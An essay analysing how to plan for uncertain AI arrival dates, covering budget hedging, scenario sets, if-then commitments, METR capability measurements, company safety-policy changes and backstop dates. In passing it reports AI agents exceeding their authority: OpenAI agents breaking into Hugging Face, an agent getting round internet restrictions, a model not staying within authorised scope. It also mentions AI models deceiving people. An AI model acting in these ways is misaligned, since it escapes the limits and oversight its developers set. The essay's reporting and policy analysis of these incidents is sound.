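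The result depends on returns diminishing quickly. In the last column of the table they diminish more slowly, with the good done growing as the square root of effort, and the current term gets 78% of the effort. If returns didn't diminish at all, the planner should put all the effort into one period, which would be the next term if leverage were equal and the current term if its leverage were above 1.25.

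This helps to explain why governments and individuals get different advice. A government or large funder can use up the best opportunities in a period, so it should spread its money. One researcher's work hardly changes how much the next can do, so each may as well specialise. Ord wants the community as a whole to have a varied portfolio, but doesn't expect every member to prepare for every date.

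The budget shares also become outdated when the forecast does. The period before 2028 alone would receive between 62% and 85% of the budget under the AI Futures Project's November estimate, assuming the same threefold leverage.

### When work for one date helps at another

The model assumed that work aimed at one period is useless in every other. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputed this in a reply to Ord's essay. Wiblin described the reply as the most upvoted comment on several forums. Greenblatt agreed that forecasts should be wide but still thought most people should focus on short timelines.

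He argues partly that planning for early AI has more leverage. Fewer people are working on the problem now, and the world will have changed less by the time an early AI arrives, so it is easier to design something that will fit. He expects early arrival to be more dangerous, which leaves more to gain by reducing the danger, and he thinks people reason better about a near and concrete future. He also gives early dates a high probability, with about a 25% chance that AI fully automates AI research within two and a half years and 50% within five.

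His other argument is that work aimed at short timelines is usually still useful if AI takes longer, while work aimed at long timelines tends to be less useful if AI comes soon. To see what this does to the sum, combine the three later periods into one, with a 72% chance. Let k be the fraction of the value of early work that carries over if AI arrives later, and let s be the share that the current term would get if nothing carried over. The best share for the current term is then

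s / (1 − k)

up to a maximum of 100%.

| Leverage of the current term | Nothing carries over | A quarter carries over | Half carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 37% | 56% |
| 2 | 44% | 58% | 88% |
| 3 | 54% | 72% | 100% |

If early work is three times as valuable as late work and half of it carries over, the planner should spend the whole budget on work for the current term, because that work helps whether AI arrives early or late, while late work helps only if AI arrives late.

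Greenblatt and Ord also expect different dates, but the table suggests that their disagreement depends less on dates than on leverage and transfer. Ord gives a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years. If those five years are the early period, leverage is 3 and half the work carries over, the early period should get 86% of the budget. Ord could therefore keep his median of 2038 and still reach advice close to Greenblatt's.

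Transfer varies a lot between projects, though the table uses a single number for it. The mayor's evacuation plan will be useful whenever the volcano erupts, but a campaign built around the current White House's priorities may be useless after the next election. Some work for short timelines could do harm later. One reader of Greenblatt's comment argued that AI companies have used the possibility of early AI as a reason to reach the front of the field and try to make AI safe there, and have sped up the whole field by doing so. In the model, such harm is a negative k. If early work does a quarter as much harm in a later timeline as late work would do good, the 54% share falls to 43%.

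Greenblatt mentioned one counterargument he took seriously. Some people think much of the available effort should go into making the long-run future as good as possible, not only into avoiding disaster, and such work may have more leverage if AI takes longer. He was unconvinced on both points but very uncertain.

Ord agreed with most of the reply when Wiblin put it to him, and said he had perhaps concentrated too much on the chance of being late. But he didn't think the reply applied to everybody. He thought someone who could have an even chance of a senior government job in AI policy by 2035 should probably pursue it. He also thought it would be a mistake to tell Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist, to drop his attempt to develop a different kind of AI with stronger safety guarantees. If governments ever want to delay superintelligence, they will find it easier to agree if somebody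 can show them a credible safe way to get its benefits later.

In the model's terms, Ord is saying that leverage differs from person to person. Greenblatt can accept this, since he was writing about most people, and Ord thinks Greenblatt is doing the right work. They still disagree about how many people are exceptions, and neither offered data on it.

The same formula also covers when to spend money. Money spent now can still do good if AI comes late, but a funder that waits may learn what works and earn a return on its savings. If a pound saved until 2029 will do twice as much good as a pound spent now, then k is one half, and with equal leverage the funder should spend 56% during the current term and save the rest. Saving makes sense only if a pound will do more than about 1.4 times as much good later as it would now. A funder that thinks early work has higher leverage would need a much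 larger gain from waiting to justify saving.

### Impact and regret

Ord suspects that many people reject slow projects because of how they would feel if they were unlucky. He imagined finishing a manuscript after three and a half years, only for transformative AI to arrive while the publisher was typesetting it, and wishing he had done something else. But he told 80,000 Hours that people should judge a project by its average value, and that no textbook on rationality recommends deciding by whether there is "some chance I feel like a chump".

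*Minimax regret* is a textbook rule that sounds similar. It defines the regret of a choice as the gap between how it turned out and how the best choice would have turned out, and picks the option whose worst regret is smallest. Suppose a quick project does 1 unit of good no matter when AI arrives, and a book does 3 units if it comes out in time and none if it doesn't.

| | AI arrives within five years | AI arrives later | Worst regret |
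|---|---|---|---|
| Quick project | 1 unit, regret 0 | 1 unit, regret 2 | 2 |
| Book | 0 units, regret 1 | 3 units, regret 0 | 1 |

Minimax regret and expected impact at Ord's odds both favour the book. Its expected impact is 80% of 3, or 2.4, compared with 1 for the quick project. Minimax regret favours the book if it would do more than twice as much good as the quick project, while expected impact at these odds favours it if it would do more than 1.25 times as much. The two rules disagree only when the book would do between 1.25 and 2 times as much good.

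Somebody who turns down a project with ten times the impact, for fear of wasting the time, is counting the regret of a book that came too late but forgetting the regret of not writing a book they had time for. In this case the second regret is nine times as large, so they aren't minimising regret. It may be easier to forget because an unwritten book leaves no abandoned manuscript behind.

Minimax regret is attractive for AI planning because it doesn't need probabilities, and experts don't agree on any. But ignoring probabilities is also its main fault, since it gives the same answer whether the chance of early AI is 1% or 99%. In this example, it always treats the chance as 50%. A planner with even a rough estimate of the odds should use that estimate.

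### Scenarios without probabilities

Governments often prefer not to assign probabilities at all. In June 2026 the UK's Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030*, which describes five ways the world could look in 2030 and deliberately does not assess how likely each one is. Think tanks also write sets of scenarios, including a set of five from the Centre for Future Generations.

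| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | Jobs | Safety and security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Beats humans at a minority of mental tasks | Losses mostly in junior and routine roles | Defences contain most harms |
| Open Frontier | Beats humans at a minority of mental tasks | Considerable losses | Widespread malicious use |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most humans at most mental tasks | Some losses, many new jobs | Mostly secure, with shared standards |
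| Transformation Economy | Matches most humans at most mental tasks | Large share of office workers displaced | Generally safe |
| Take-Off | Beats experts at virtually all mental tasks | Widespread losses | AI systems with hidden goals control critical systems |

The office built the stories from six factors that it considered both important and uncertain, such as how capable AI becomes, how widely people use it and how far countries cooperate. It first used this method in 2023, when it developed an earlier set with the help of more than 70 experts. That set had five factors with two extremes each, which gives 32 combinations. The office removed the incoherent ones, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, rather than the most likely.

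GO-Science leaves out probabilities on principle. It distinguishes risk from deep uncertainty, in which people don't know even the range of possible outcomes, and argues that no calculation can resolve deep uncertainty. In the stories, the British government does nothing new, so that officials can add a policy to each one and see how well it would work.

This works well when the same policy helps in every story. Even in Slow Burn, where AI causes less disruption than people expected, cyberattacks that use AI are common. Officials can therefore see that they should strengthen cyber defences without knowing which story is most likely.

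This approach works less well when a policy helps in some scenarios and wastes money in others. Suppose a fund for displaced office workers costs £1 billion, saves £3 billion in either Transformation Economy or Take-Off, and saves nothing in the other three scenarios. The fund is worth having if those two scenarios have a combined probability above one in three, but the set doesn't include probabilities. An official who treats all five as equally likely would give the two a combined 40% and approve the fund. If the office had written two more mild scenarios, the same official would give them 29% and reject it. The decision would then depend on how many scenarios the office wrote, even though nothing about AI had changed.

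A similar problem affects the date. Take-Off is the only story in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all mental tasks by 2030, so treating the five stories equally gives this a 20% chance. That is close to Ord's one in five for transformative AI within five years, but less than half of what Kokotajlo's January forecast gave for a similar milestone. In the other four stories, AI hasn't reached that level when the story ends. Each has a short outlook to 2040, but the set gives officials much more help with how fast AI might improve before 2030 than with what to do if AI reaches that level in 2035. Ord's forecast puts more than half of the probability in 2038 or later.

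There is little evidence that scenario sets change decisions. GO-Science reports that departments across government have used the earlier set to test their policies, and that it is in regular demand. But GO-Science is describing its own product, and officials may find a workshop interesting without changing anything. A policy that a department rewrote because it had failed in one of the scenarios would be much better evidence. The AI Futures Project's crash programme on verification is an example of that kind, but it came out of a single dated scenario. Having five scenarios should at least reduce the anchoring that Brookings warned about.

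Officials could also keep the stories and add the odds themselves, using several forecasters instead of one. If the fund for displaced workers passed under both Ord's odds and Kokotajlo's, the department could approve it without deciding who was right. If it passed only under Kokotajlo's, officials would at least know that their decision depended on the date.

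## The case for triggers in place of dates

Officials who can't agree whether AI will outperform human experts in 2028 or 2045 may still agree on what they would do if it happened, and a plan built on triggers makes use of that agreement.

### If this capability, then these safeguards

In AI policy, triggers usually take the form of *if-then commitments*. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the idea with METR in 2023, explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The developer commits to having certain safeguards in place if an AI model has a certain capability, and to delaying the model's release, or even its development, until they are. Three months later, Karnofsky (2024) suggested capabilities that could serve as the condition.

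His main example concerns weapons of mass destruction. The tripwire, as he calls it, is an AI's ability to coach a malicious person with no relevant expertise through making and releasing one. He has in mind somebody with a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months, who would have a better than 10% chance of success.

The ideal test would give the AI to a group of such people and see whether they succeeded more often than a group without it. Nobody can run that test, because it would mean making the weapons. Researchers can instead replace the dangerous steps with harmless laboratory tasks, or have a human expert play the part of the AI over Slack to learn where help matters most. Most often they ask the AI questions about chemistry and biology. These questions are easier than the real task, so an AI that does badly on them probably can't coach anybody, but doing well doesn't show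 that it can.

In the example, the safeguards must stop even a determined user from getting weapons advice out of the model, and make it highly unlikely that terrorists could steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. A developer that can't do both should not release the model or even keep a copy of it. Karnofsky thinks that in practice this means pausing development when warning signs appear, before the AI reaches the tripwire. He recommends a buffer, so that the safeguards become compulsory once tests suggest the capability is close.

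### Why people with different dates can sign

Karnofsky's main argument is that people who disagree about timelines can support the same commitment. Those who think the capability is imminent can support it because they expect it to produce real safeguards soon, and those who think the capability is decades away can support it because they expect to pay for little beyond some tests. Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, could sign the same document without discussing when AI will arrive.

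A trigger also can't expire the way a date can, so an uneventful 2027 wouldn't discredit it as Randaly feared it would discredit *AI 2027*. Unlike a hedged budget, a trigger doesn't need a probability for each period. It applies expensive measures only to the models that need them, which matters to anyone who thinks most AI is harmless.

By September 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published policies along these lines, and sixteen companies had announced that they intended to. But these steps required little of the companies at the time, because Karnofsky and most others thought that no existing model was near a tripwire. What a company does when one of its models reaches a tripwire is better evidence of its commitment than a published policy.

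The agreement also covers less than it seems to. Good security takes a long time to build, so a developer that begins on the day its AI passes the test will have nothing ready. The Carnegie Endowment paper would therefore have the company predict when its models will reach the tripwire and staff its security team accordingly. That prediction is a timeline, so Erdil and Kokotajlo may agree on which safeguards a dangerous AI needs and still disagree about whether to pay for them this year.

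### How early a trigger has to come

The trigger has to sit far enough below the dangerous level for the response to take effect in time. The distance needed depends on the speed of progress.

METR's *time horizon* is a convenient measure for an example. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that an AI completes at a given success rate, normally 50%. Suppose that an AI becomes dangerous when its horizon reaches a month of work, about 167 hours, and that the response takes 12 months. If the horizon doubles every d months, it will double 12/d times during the response, so the trigger has to sit at

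167 / 2^(12/d) hours

METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months, which gives 1.7 doublings in a year and a trigger at about 51 hours. In January 2026 it put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, which gives 4.1 doublings and a trigger at about 10 hours. Several later estimates, including one by Anthropic in June, were close to four months, which puts the trigger at 21 hours.

The planner has to choose a setting before knowing which pace will hold. The table shows how many months of warning each setting would give.

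| Trigger set at | Horizon doubles every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 hours | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| 21 hours | 21 | 12 | 9 |
| 10 hours | 29 | 16 | 12 |

A planner who wrongly trusts the slow estimate gets five months' warning for a response that takes twelve. One who wrongly trusts the fast estimate acts 17 months early. For a safeguard such as better security, acting too early is usually much less harmful than acting too late.

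A trigger therefore replaces a forecast of the date with a forecast of the pace. This is some improvement, since anyone can track the pace and correct the estimate. But estimates of the pace also change. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* points out that METR's original report already mentioned a possible speed-up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months, but had only six data points to support it. A planner who had set a trigger at 51 hours based on the main estimate would have had to lower it to 10 hours within a year.

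The success rate matters as much as the number of hours. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, that model had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and only 27 minutes at 80%, a gap of about 3.4 doublings. If both horizons double every four months, a trigger set at 80% success would go off almost 14 months later than one set at the same number of hours and 50% success. Two governments that agreed on "ten hours" without specifying the success rate could therefore expect the trigger to go off at dates more than a year apart.

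### What the tests can still measure

METR said in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current set of tasks. Of the three settings in the table, only the 10-hour one was below that limit. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, so a government that had chosen the 10-hour setting would have started its response that month and finished in February 2027. With either of the other settings, it would have been waiting for a measurement that METR could not reliably provide.

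It might not have waited long. The forum post *Over eight months of progress in two* estimated the horizon of Anthropic's next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, by converting its gain on a general index of AI capabilities into doublings. It arrived at 2.9 doublings in two months, or a horizon of 87 hours. Nobody measured this horizon, and the conversion may be wrong. If it was roughly right, the AI passed the settings at 21 and 51 hours in a single release and was less than one doubling from the dangerous level. The calculation above assumes smooth growth, but companies release models one at a time, and a large jump can use up most of the warning time.

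METR's newer work hasn't solved the problem. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes agents that can complete some tasks that would take people weeks, but doesn't give a dependable number to set a trigger by. METR has also introduced an *expenditure horizon*, which concerns when AI agents become more expensive than people. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains that this measure can be used to learn a good deal about what AI can do alone but very little about how much it speeds up human researchers.

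Several companies and forecasters now care most about that speed-up, but it is hard to measure in experiments. In early 2025 METR found that experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI than without it. In the follow-up, METR (2026) estimated that developers from the original group took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the true speed-up may be much higher, because the developers and tasks that AI helps most may have dropped out of the experiment. If so, measuring the speed-up gets harder as people depend more on AI.

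Companies can also run out of tests that are hard enough for their models. *Wunan's Shortform* quotes a complaint that one model scored close to the maximum on every AI research test in its official safety document. Easy tests can only rule a danger out, and they can't do that once the AI has nearly mastered them. The company then has to rely on judgement, at about the time when its decisions start to have serious consequences.

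Karnofsky expected many of these problems. He wrote that it will probably never be possible to rule out completely that an AI has a tripwire capability. He also wrote that nobody should assume if-then commitments would be ready if dangerous capabilities came within a few years. He thought the commitments suited sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents, which have no obvious point at which to act.

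A different complaint is that people don't notice when a condition has come true. The LessWrong post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines a 2020 commitment to pause AI development if an AI deceived people or pretended to share their goals. AI models have now done these things or come close, and nobody has paused for that reason. The example is a bit unfair, because nobody signed such a commitment in 2020 and the conditions are so vague that people could argue for years about whether an AI had met them. But it is a good argument for writing down the condition and the test early, before people get used to the behaviour. Whether a written commitment holds is a separate problem, and there were several cases of it in 2026.

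### Anthropic rewrites its pledge

In 2024, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was close to Karnofsky's model. The company defined levels of capability, set security and safety measures for each, and committed to pausing deployment and development as needed to meet those requirements.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, weakened the company's commitment to pause. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

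Karnofsky had allowed for something similar, suggesting that early voluntary commitments could let a company stop complying if a rival that ignores the rules is close to building a more capable AI. Anthropic's exception is broader because it doesn't require competitors to be breaking any rules. A company in a close race rarely has a significant lead, so the exception is likely to apply in most of the situations where a pause would matter.

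Anthropic's reason for this was that the world might be no safer if it stopped and a less careful company kept going. But the same was true in 2024, when it made the original promise. The Carnegie paper warned against expecting voluntary commitments to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities in the long run, and suggested using those commitments as a prototype for regulation.

### OpenAI reaches Critical

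OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates how dangerous the company's models are in several fields, and "critical" is the highest rating. In the version Karnofsky described in 2024, OpenAI would continue developing a model only if its risk after safeguards was "high" or lower.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, and two days later began rolling the model out to selected customers. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI reserved the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers.

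OpenAI was the judge throughout. To its credit, it acted when it couldn't rule the capability out, before it was sure, which is how Karnofsky's buffer should work. It also added safeguards, at least by restricting who could use what. It is harder to tell whether the release would have broken the 2024 rule, because that rule counted only the risk remaining after safeguards, and OpenAI also estimated how much risk its safeguards removed.

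The longest halts that summer and autumn were instead caused by the behaviour of OpenAI's own agents. In July a group of them broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test, and OpenAI later paused part of its training for two weeks. In September, after another agent got round restrictions on internet access, OpenAI paused training and some other uses of its most capable models. Reuters reported that the company had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. By early December its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was the latest frontier model, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*.

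An incident can work as a trigger, and may work better than a capability test in one respect. Everyone can see that a break-in has happened, but experts can argue for months about whether an AI is capable of one. However, an incident triggers action only after somebody has been harmed. This is tolerable for a break-in at a software company, but not for the kind of event that Karnofsky's example is meant to prevent.

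### Two years of progress in one

One revealing case from 2026 concerned a threshold in Anthropic's policy for *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps even more. The company would cross the threshold when AI sped up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then the company planned to have security strong enough to stop the world's best-resourced hackers, and to monitor everything that happened inside its own AI development.

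There had been earlier arguments about how close it was. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company hadn't adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that AI had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. He based this on the amount of code the company's staff were producing, which was eight times as much per day as in 2021 to 2024. Others at METR disagreed with him. Doubling each researcher's output also doesn't necessarily double the pace of progress, which depends on computing power for experiments too.

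In August, Anthropic reported that its AI was improving less than twice as fast as before. It invited METR to check, and from 12 August to 29 October METR's researchers examined internal test scores, including those of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 key staff. They published their report on 5 November. The main estimates of the speedup come from these two reports.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
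|---|---|
| Anthropic's August risk report | Less than 2 times |
| METR's calculation from Anthropic's private numbers | 1.97 times |
| Anthropic's safety document for Claude Opus 5.5, September | At least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic's safety document for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR's November report, test scores only | 1.9 times (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's November report, overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 to 3 would not surprise it) |
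| Toby Ord's reading of the test scores | 1.4 times |

Anthropic's August statement was true, because 1.97 is less than 2. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR nevertheless concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

Some of the differences come from timing. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the August report covered events only up to 15 July. Anthropic also had better models than those available to the public. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that finished training between July and October. METR's figure was higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it included the newest of the three. A trigger that relies on published models, or on reports that appear every few months, goes off late, and the delay matters most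 when progress is fastest.

Ord's lower figure comes from a different reading of the same scores. He thinks they make progress look faster than the underlying trend, because Anthropic's Mythos models came out of a much larger training run, and a larger run usually brings a one-off jump. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic had redacted, not on the scores. METR has said that the redacted evidence made it take the finding more seriously. Ord may be right about the scores and still wrong about the pace, but outsiders can't tell without seeing that evidence.

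Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises other doubts that METR itself listed. The scores come from tasks that are easy to check, and may exaggerate the improvement in messier work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. Progress could also be faster than estimated, if automating more of the research speeds it up further.

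Mowshowitz reports that METR's Ajeya Cotra judged that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold already. Even with agreed numbers, whether it had would depend on what the threshold measures. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. If the total speed-up is 1.9x, AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, so the speed-up due to AI is about 1.7x. A rule about the pace of progress would be close to met, while a rule about AI's own contribution would be further off. The choice of baseline makes a similar difference, and by November these definitions decided whether the company had to act.

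### What Anthropic did next

In filings for its public share sale, Anthropic warned investors on 2 November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November, five days after METR's report, it declared the threshold met. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current ones. The safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company's newest released model, was dated 9 November and stated that this model had not met the threshold, though the company was uncertain.

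Both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is going. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* explains that the policy covers a doubling that specialists anticipate as well as one they observe. This is the buffer that Karnofsky recommended, and in that respect the policy worked. The company declared the threshold met without waiting for proof, shortly before it sold shares. It may have helped that a company can face legal trouble for leaving an important risk out of a prospectus, but not for leaving it out of most safety documents.

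The action was much less clear than the declaration. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic said in the filing only that it was evaluating the implications. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, promised after METR's report that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its policy and what new safety and security steps it was taking. But the plan had been to have the safeguards in place by the time the company reached the line. Announcing new steps after reaching it suggests that the trigger was set too late.

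This trigger would have been very hard to set early enough. METR dates the start of the acceleration to about October 2025, and by October 2026 the pace had roughly doubled. If the promised security took a year to build, the company would have had to begin when there was no acceleration to measure. In one version of Lifland and colleagues' forecast, AI was speeding up progress by 1.2 times in May 2026, so a trigger at 1.2 would have given five or six months' warning. When a quantity's growth speeds up its further growth, a trigger on some earlier sign, such as how long AI can write code without help, may be the only way to get a year's warning.

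A pause was even less likely than new security. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from Anthropic's first prospectus that the company would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did, and that its business plan depended on AI improving AI. The founders did tell investors that developing AI safely might require slowing progress, particularly when AI itself was driving that progress. They have since moved some way towards outside supervision, and Amodei has published a second essay in favour of pacing AI development that proposes legislation.

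METR's role is the best part of this record. It had far more access than outsiders usually get, and it corrected a public claim by Anthropic, which had invited it in. But Anthropic could redact whatever it liked, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but argued that publishing what was driving the speed-up would help others go faster too. That concern is reasonable and will apply to any trigger based on how AI companies do their research. The public can't have a measurement that is both precise and confidential, and in this case it has to trust METR.

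A newer arrangement may let outsiders see when Anthropic has crossed a threshold, though Anthropic will still decide how to respond. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, on 15 October six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. They can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

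### Adding a date

In all of these cases, the trigger does nothing until somebody declares that its condition has been met. That may not happen if the test gives no clear result, the evidence is secret or the rule is rewritten first. A *backstop date* deals with this by requiring the action on a certain day even if nobody has declared anything.

The European Union considered a rule of this kind and then abandoned half of it. Its AI Act sets duties for *high-risk* AI, such as systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Companies were waiting for late technical standards that would explain how to comply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that the duties should begin only after it had confirmed that the standards and other support were ready. The delay after confirmation would be six months for uses such as hiring and twelve months for AI built into regulated products.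 Without confirmation, the duties would begin anyway on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

The law that entered into force in July 2026 kept those two dates and dropped the condition. The European Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates because they give companies legal certainty, and a firm can't budget around an announcement whose date it doesn't know. The condition could only have brought the duties forward, so removing it left the latest dates in the proposal. The public therefore won't benefit any sooner if the standards are ready a year early.

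The European trigger was unusual because it depended on whether the regulators were ready, not on whether the AI was dangerous. But the episode suggests that when legislators have both a date and a condition, they are more likely to keep the date, because it is simpler to write into law and nobody has to judge whether it has arrived.

The gain from a backstop can be estimated with the forecast by Kokotajlo that Ord reported. Suppose there is an even chance that a trigger fails, because the test is unreadable or the company changes its policy. Without a backstop, the safeguards are missing in 50% of cases. Now add a rule that work on the safeguards, which takes 12 months, has to begin by January 2028. They will be ready by January 2029, and will come too late only if the trigger fails *and* the AI arrives before then. Kokotajlo gave that arrival a 28% chance, so the risk falls to

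0.5 × 0.28 = 14%

| Backstop date | Safeguards ready by | Chance of arrival before then | Chance that safeguards are missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Only if the trigger works | – | 50% |
| January 2036 | January 2037 | 76% | 38% |
| January 2032 | January 2033 | 63% | 32% |
| January 2028 | January 2029 | 28% | 14% |

This assumes that the trigger is no more likely to fail if AI comes early. It probably is, because fast progress can outrun the tests, and in the worst case the figure for January 2028 would be 28%. Either way, the backstop is useful only if it comes early, since a date in the 2030s would leave most of the risk in place.

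An early date may force the company to act before it needs to, since on the same forecast there is a 72% chance that the AI arrives after January 2029. Acting early would be a modest waste for better security or regular outside inspections, but it could be an enormous one for a pause in development. Sceptics who signed because they expected to give up little would then have good reason to object. A sensible hybrid sets a date for the preparation and keeps the condition for the pause.

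Dates can also guard against failures of measurement. A rule could require a new reading every three months and treat a missing or unreadable one as if the AI had passed the threshold. OpenAI did roughly this in August when it acted on a capability it couldn't rule out. Such a rule would give a company whose tests had reached their limit a strong incentive to build better ones. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has since published a measure of how well its basic models predict text and suggested using it to track the pace of progress. A measure like this may be less likely than a set of tasks to reach its limit, although the company would still be supplying its own figures.

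A safeguard should take effect when either its date arrives or its trigger condition is met. Loosening a restriction should require both, as in *AI 2040*, where the cap on AI relaxes only once the date has arrived and the condition has been met.

The backstop date has to change when the forecast does. In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated a 35% to 65% chance of arrival before 2028. If the trigger fails half the time, even a backstop of January 2027 would leave an 18% to 33% chance of arrival before the safeguards were ready in January 2028. An organisation that had chosen a January 2028 backstop a year before that estimate, using the best forecast then available, would have to bring it forward by at least a year to regain roughly the protection it thought it had.

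## Whether a range persuades less than a date

A plan has no effect until someone with money or authority adopts it, so its authors also have to consider what will persuade people. Many accept that the date is uncertain but still name a single year in public, because they expect a range to leave their audience unmoved. Even Randaly, who criticized *AI 2027* on LessWrong, accepted that precise forecasts win attention and motivate people.

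The belief that a range persuades less than a date combines several claims. One is that a near date moves people more than a distant one, which political scientists have tested in the case of AI. Another is that people trust a single number more than a range, which psychologists have tested with numbers about sea levels, unemployment and baseball. Even if both are true, a predicted year can pass without incident, and the harm from that is the hardest part to measure.

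### Whether a nearer date persuades more

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults about losing jobs to AI. They divided people at random into four groups, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Three groups read that experts expected machine learning and robotics to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The year given was 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The fourth group read nothing about timing.

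Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, and rated their confidence in those estimates and their worry about losing work. They also gave their views on policies including limits on automation, retraining funds and a universal basic income.

The year made very little difference. According to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025), shorter timelines generally made people no more worried about job loss and no keener on any of the policies. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a date, those people were more worried about unemployment than the group that hadn't, but they wanted the same policies. The only date that significantly raised worry by itself was 2060. Menon and Zhang suggested that people might have found it more believable than a warning of imminent disruption. (The university's news story opens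 by claiming that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which is hard to square with either result.)

Even the extra worry in the combined groups may have nothing to do with dates. Those people had also just read a list of professions that AI could replace, and the list alone might have worried them.

The experiment can rule out a large effect of the date but not a small one. If the groups were roughly equal in size, each had about 610 people. On a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, chance alone would produce a gap of three percentage points or more between two such groups nearly a third of the time. Menon and Zhang asked about jobs, and people may react differently to a date for losing control of AI. They also did not test how much people believed the experts.

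Public opinion may also have changed since then. In Verasight's *68% of Americans expect AI to cause widespread job losses* (2026), a May poll of 1,000 people, only 11% disagreed that this would happen within ten years. A warning about 2030 would tell most of them little they didn't already expect.

Still, this is the most direct evidence on which year to name, and it doesn't support picking an early one to alarm the public. It doesn't help with choosing between a year and a range, because every text that mentioned timing gave exactly one year.

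### Whether people trust a range less

Psychologists use the term *confidence heuristic* for the tendency to assume that confident people know more. Earlier studies found that people prefer advisers who give more precise estimates, and that they prefer overconfident advisers to accurate ones when they can't easily check who was right. Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive are hard to check in this way, since nobody can tell whether one was right until the date has passed or the AI is here.

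People dislike some ways of expressing uncertainty more than others. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which 4,806 people forecast an uncertain event, received advice and judged it. People rated advisers who said they were "not sure" worse than confident ones. They did not rate advisers lower for giving a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or for calling one event more likely than another. When choosing between two advisers, they more often picked the one whose advice was uncertain. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* mentions one exception: people didn't like it when an adviser who seemed confident added the word "probably".

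*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) also reports a difference between numbers and words, in a set of British experiments. In the first, one group read that 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. A second group also read that the true number lay between 1,413,000 and 1,555,000. A third read the same estimate with a sentence saying it was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower. The table gives the pooled results of four online experiments like this, with 4,249 people in total. The results are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. Researchers usually call a change of 0.2 small and one of 0.5 moderate.

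| What the researchers added to the estimate | Trust in the number | Trust in its source |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| A sentence saying it was uncertain | −0.55 | −0.21 |

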